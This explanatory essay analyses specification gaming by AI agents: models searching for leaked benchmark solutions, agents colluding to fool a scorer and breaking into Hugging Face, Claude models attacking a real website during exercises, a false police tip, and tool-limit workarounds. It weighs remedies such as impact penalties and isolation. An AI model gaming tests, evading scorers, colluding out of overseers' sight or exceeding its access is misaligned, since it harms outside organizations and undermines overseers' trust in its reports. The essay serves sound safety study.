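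Programmers had already solved these problems in later versions of the projects. Gui removed those versions and cut off the internet, but nearly every model still looked for them. The models usually first tried to solve the problem themselves. When they got stuck, they searched the project's records for a later solution, and some then searched the rest of the computer.

Gui lists the kinds of search each model tried on each problem, but not how many of the three runs included one. We can still estimate a range for nine of the last ten problems, leaving out one where Gui considers some of the searching ordinary engineering. On these nine, the eight models attempted a search in 35 of the 72 combinations of model and problem. Each of those 35 combinations had an attempt in at least one of its three runs, so between 35 and 105 of the 216 runs included one, or 16 to 49 percent. MiniMax M3.1 Flash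 made an attempt on eight of the nine problems, and Kimi K2.7 on none. Claude Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui regards as cheating on any of the full set of 20 problems.

These figures depend on a broad definition of an attempt, which can include listing the libraries installed on the computer, something a programmer might do for honest reasons. But Gui counts remembering the published solution from training as honest. In both cases the model gets the answer without working it out, so where to draw the boundary of the intended class is partly a choice.

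### A learned shortcut?

Gui argues that this behaviour is "a *learned shortcut*" and "not a sign of intelligence". Developers often make training tasks from old versions of software, and sometimes leave the later solution in the files by mistake. A model that looks for the solution earns the reward, and training strengthens the habit of searching. This would explain why different models searched in similar ways, and why they kept searching when there was nothing to find.

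Gui did not train any models, so the study doesn't test this explanation directly, but other experiments support it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on the others, which makes sense if models learned much of this behavior from training on code.

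*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a more direct experiment. The researchers took models that had gone through character training, which is meant to give a model stable values or rules, and trained them further on coding tasks that they could game. The models still learned to game the tasks.

Using a learned shortcut can still take some intelligence. One model in Gui's study inferred that it was in a benchmark, guessed how someone had prepared the files, and searched accordingly. Training may have taught it to look for an answer, while it used its general knowledge to guess where one might be. Murphy's Tetris program behaved similarly when it kept following a rule that had worked in its recording after the situation had changed.

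### Harder tasks or more capable models?

The best evidence on how difficulty affects exploitation comes from Thaman's harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but required more work to solve honestly. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard versions. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

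A simple model shows why this might happen. Suppose that honest work succeeds with probability h and a shortcut with probability s. A system that cares only about its score takes the shortcut when

s > h

If s is 0.6 and a harder task lowers h from 0.9 to 0.5, the system switches to the shortcut. Real AI models don't switch this completely. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited only 22.3 percent of the harder tasks. But judging by this simple model, the difficulty of the honest solution seems to matter only relative to that of the shortcut.

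This may explain a seemingly contrary result. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, and counted a solution as gaming if it passed every test. The gaming rate was among the highest on the easy problems. To game a hard problem, a model still had to solve the rest of it.

In Gui's study, too, more models tended to make attempts on harder problems. The two problems without any attempts were minor fixes, such as correcting an email address. But Gui measures difficulty by how much a model's scores vary between runs, so a problem that a model always fails would not count as hard. The result therefore applies to problems at the edge of a model's ability and may not hold for those far beyond it.

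The link with capability is weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of Thaman's tasks without any detected exploits, while o3 completed 87.9 percent and had one of the highest exploit rates. By the author's own calculation, the correlation between completion rate and exploit rate across all 13 models is only about 0.26, which could easily be chance with so few models.

How developers train a model seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training, but V3 then learned mostly from examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6 percent, and R1-Zero's was 13.9 percent. Thaman cautions that the two also differ in other parts of their later training. Capability may still affect which exploits are possible, since some of the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested before reasoning training couldn't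 get far enough in a task to game it.

### Familiar misbehaviour

Apart from the 2026 incidents on live systems, most of these departures involved ordinary actions on a computer. The agents read files, changed tests, copied answers and reported work they hadn't done. FunSearch's programs had done something similar when they altered an answer key.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also designed settings in which a customer service model could improve its ratings by sending the feedback link less often to angry customers, and an email assistant could keep its user from seeing a message that recommended a better assistant.

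Dharna and colleagues describe a few cases in which a quantity did start to grow unchecked. The AI Scientist, a system that plans and runs its own machine learning experiments, had a two-hour limit for running its code. After one experiment took too long, it tried to change the limit to four hours, a modest extension. In another run, it rewrote a program to keep launching itself until it crashed.

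The closest parallel to the smiling faces came from OpenAI, where a team overoptimized a language model to write text with positive sentiment. A second model scored the text and apparently rated wedding parties higher than almost anything else. The language model then steered every story the team tested towards a wedding party, however the story began. Paul Christiano, who worked on the project, suggested that the scoring model was a weak judge of sentiment and was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The parties were ordinary, but the lack of variety was nearly as extreme as it could be.

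## Is extremity the hazard, or is it something else?

The wedding parties harmed nobody, and neither did most of the other surprising solutions in the record. They still interest people who worry about AI, because the same kind of search might produce a dangerous solution in a more capable system. The danger may come from optimizers tending towards extremes, or it may come from objectives leaving things out, if those omissions do damage when a system acts somewhere that matters.

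### The case that extremes are dangerous

Yudkowsky's edge instantiation hypothesis supports the view that extremity is the hazard, since much of what people value is lost at the edges of the solution space. For example, a universe with as many paperclips as possible contains no people, and a machine that made people as safe as possible would leave them no freedom.

On this view, the paused game and the circling boat were harmless because those programs had so few options. Yudkowsky expects trouble when a system gains new options or learns to search more of the ones it has. At first, a machine whose goal is to produce human smiles might be able to do so only by making people happy, so its developers would see nothing wrong. Once it could rearrange matter on a small scale, it could switch to making tiny molecular smiles without its goal changing.

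A simple calculation shows how quickly new options can make old tests irrelevant. Suppose that a program can choose among n plans, and that a new ability adds m more. If we know nothing about how the plans compare, each is equally likely to score highest, so

probability that the best plan is a new one = m / (n + m)

With 100 old plans and 900 new ones, this is 90 percent. The true figure could be higher, because new abilities often give a program more control over its score.

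### The case that mismatches are dangerous

Krakovna and colleagues support the view that the hazard is something other than extremity. They attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. When the aim is only to test an algorithm, they consider specification gaming a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to do what the objective asks. With the right objective, the same ingenuity leads to solutions like Move 37.

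If they are right, the danger depends on how often a system departs from what people want and how much damage it can do when it does:

expected harm = number of runs × share of runs that depart × average damage per departure

The formula doesn't include how strange a departure looks. At a departure rate of 1 percent, 10,000 runs produce 100 departures. If these are paused games of Tetris, they harm nobody, but 100 false reports to the police could waste weeks of work.

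Dharna and colleagues make a similar point about a household robot whose objective is to reduce visible clutter. The robot might hide things in the wrong cabinets, which is only inconvenient in a home. They find the implications alarming once developers use such systems more widely, including in fusion reactors.

Strong optimization can still be harmful on this view. Krakovna and colleagues warn that even a slight error in the objective can lead a very good algorithm to a solution far from the intended one, when a weaker algorithm would have stayed closer. Both sides agree that stronger systems need better objectives, but they disagree about the last term in the formula, the average damage per departure. If optimizers tend towards extremes, this damage should grow as systems gain more options, because the best-scoring plan will often use whatever is within reach. If mismatches are the problem,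 the damage could grow or stay small, depending on the objective and the setting.

### Surprise and harm

If strangeness made solutions dangerous, we would expect the harmful cases to be surprising and the expected ones to be safe. But there are documented cases of all four combinations:

| | Little or no harm | Harm, or a serious risk of it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | Paused Tetris; flipped Lego block; Move 37 | Break-in at Hugging Face; false tip to the police; strained fusion reactor |
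| Expected | AlphaGo Zero's standard openings | Claude's attacks on real systems during security exercises |

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, improved by playing against itself. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says that over 40 days of training it discovered all the corner patterns that human players had refined over thousands of years. We would expect a strong player to find moves that other strong players use.

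The expected but harmful case comes from cybersecurity exercises in which Anthropic's testers asked its Claude models to attack simulated targets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. But The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

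In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that the models "never deviated from attempting to solve the exercises they were given". The testers had asked for attacks and got them, so they were surprised by the network connection rather than the solution.

The case fits imperfectly, because Anthropic still calls the models' actions misaligned. In some runs, the models tried to stop the task, so their developers could reasonably have hoped for more caution in the other runs. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway.

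Still, the case shows that a solution can do harm without being surprising, and the paused game shows that a surprising solution can be harmless. Extreme quantities are also neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. The 23-metre lens was extremely long and harmed nobody, while the attacks on the company's website did not push any obvious quantity to its limit. But a few hand-picked cases can't show how strongly surprise and harm are correlated. Surprising solutions may well be more dangerous on average, because nobody has prepared for them.

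### Harmless for lack of options

Someone who thinks extremes are the danger can object that most of the harmless programs in the record were incapable of serious harm. Murphy's program paused the game, which looks mundane because the program could only press the eight buttons of a game controller and could do nothing worse with them than lose.

We can express this objection with probabilities. Let A be the hypothesis that optimizers tend towards solutions with large effects on the world, and B the hypothesis that they don't. An observation changes the odds of A against B by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give it. In a closed game no plan has a large effect on the world, so

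P(no large effect | A) / P(no large effect | B) = 1 / 1 = 1

The odds don't change, no matter how many such games we look at. They would change if we looked at a system with access to the outside world. Suppose such a system has a large effect in 50 percent of cases if A is true and in 5 percent if B is true (both numbers are invented). Then a harmless case multiplies the odds of A by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and a case with a large effect multiplies them by 10.

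The objection is serious. Many of the solutions in the record were physically mundane, but often the setting guaranteed this. The record still shows that designers leave things out of their objectives, but we can infer little from it about what a less restricted system would do. Two incidents from July 2026 are better evidence on this point, because the systems involved could affect real organizations.

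### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attack that lasted several days. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI to find out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

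On July 8, OpenAI started an experiment with tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to get past the defences of a piece of software and retrieve a particular piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, so an agent could pass them only by taking a shortcut. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

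OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent sent hundreds of work assignments to others. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce the required data for any of their tasks. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject data obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or alter the records. These efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and that they joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check the agents were worried about, so they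 could have passed with the data they already had.

This case supports the first position better than any other in this record. Like the broom in Soares's example, the agents had a pass-or-fail objective, a solution that already worked, and some doubt about whether it did. They kept looking for ways to make a pass more likely, and the benchmark's scoring apparently didn't penalize the harm to an outside company.

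The incident also fits the second position. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that every objective has a physical form, such as a reward function stored on a computer. Designers often assume that an agent can't affect it, which is true in a sealed simulator but not in the real world. Their example is a traffic management system whose designers assume that the road network's software has no security flaws. OpenAI's experiment also depended on false assumptions, including that the tasks were possible and that the agents were isolated.

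Unlike the broom, some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, in order to get information for the others. An agent pursuing only its own score would have had little reason to take that risk. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 percent of the agents used the message board.

Whether the break-in counts as physically mundane depends on how much of it we look at. Each agent wrote messages, ran commands and read files, much as a programmer does, but together the 700 agents carried out an organized attack on a company. The search did not produce the large number of agents, since OpenAI had launched them, but OpenAI had not told them to work together.

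These figures are approximate. The agents produced so much text that METR had to rely on other AI agents for much of the analysis, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. A small part of the original agents' activity was also missing from its data. METR didn't investigate a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

The other incident was much smaller. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages was about an unsolved case and had a tip form.

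The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that they did not rule out submitting forms. The model's three-sentence tip said that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic says the model was apparently only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone.

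The tip did little damage. The police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days after it happened. The police, who say they heard about it on October 7, called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

Filling in a form is about as ordinary as pausing a game, but this form went to a police department. On a copy of the page inside a closed test, the same three sentences would have harmed nobody. The model did nothing to limit the harm except leave the contact fields empty, and a more convincing tip might have wasted a detective's time. This case therefore supports the view that a system's reach matters more than how strange its actions are.

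Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other kinds of misbehaviour, and says that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". In some cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around a limit in one of its tools, or reached data without paying the required fee. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that the models also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which were processed. Other cases were more serious, such as running commands on an outside server through a flaw in the server's software.

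These models had access to the internet, and most of what they did with it was minor, which is weak evidence against a general tendency towards large effects. It is weak because developers train such models to avoid harm, and that training may explain the small effects. The model that sent the tip also had little reason to do more, since any example task was enough, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a test to pass and could not pass it honestly.

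Anthropic attributes most of the misbehaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Defenders of the first position could point out that the broom was persistent too. If so, the hazard depends on how far a system will go before it gives up, and a persistent system can do a lot of harm without pushing any physical quantity to its limit.

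### What each remedy would catch

If large effects are the danger, an obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for them from the score:

penalized score = F(x) − λI(x)

Here F(x) is the original score of a plan x, I(x) measures its impact on the world, and λ is a positive number that determines how much impact counts. For Mickey's broom, let I(x) be the number of buckets of water. Four buckets fill the cauldron with a probability of 0.999, and 4,000 buckets raise this to 0.9999. The flood scores lower than the four buckets if

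λ × (4,000 − 4) > 0.9999 − 0.999

which is true whenever λ is more than about 0.00000023. Even a tiny penalty therefore prevents the flood, because the extra water adds so little to the score. This could also work for other plans that have large side effects in return for a slightly higher chance of success.

But wedging up the float with a stick uses no water, so for any positive λ it beats carrying four buckets. The penalty also wouldn't stop a program from pausing Tetris, and might even encourage it, since a paused game changes less than one that continues.

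It is less clear what a penalty would do about the 2026 incidents. The false tip added only a few dozen words to a database. A break-in at a company can consist mostly of reading files, so it would score low on a measure of physical change. The designers would have to decide in advance that access to other people's computers counts as a large impact. Yudkowsky says that finding a general measure that matches what people mean by "impact" is an open problem. A penalty based on such a measure would also have to allow the large effects people want, such as a cure for a common disease.

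Another remedy is to keep a system close to what people would do, as quantilizers are meant to. This would probably have prevented both 2026 incidents. Few people taking a test would break into another company to find out how it was graded, and few would invent evidence about a murder when asked for an example task. But the attacks during Anthropic's security exercises might still have happened, since a human expert who believed the targets were simulated might have attacked them too.

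Staying close to human behaviour would also exclude good surprises such as Move 37. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human corner patterns, then discarded some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. A program limited to human play would probably not have found these new patterns.

Those who see mismatches as the danger would correct the objective or the instructions. A rule against submitting forms would probably have prevented the false tip. Giving agents credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible might have helped in the ExploitGym experiment. Many of the earlier patches worked the first time, so this approach has a reasonable record, at least with weaker systems. But designers can only correct an omission they have noticed. Here they noticed after the systems had acted on real organizations, and they took more than two months to notice the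 tip.

Developers can also restrict what a system can reach. After these incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests. As long as the isolation holds, this should prevent false tips and attacks on real companies, including kinds nobody has thought of. OpenAI also meant to isolate its agents, so isolation isn't easy to achieve. Restricting access also makes a system less useful, because many jobs people want agents to do require the internet. And it makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, since a model in a closed environment may cause no harm for the same reason that Murphy's program didn't.
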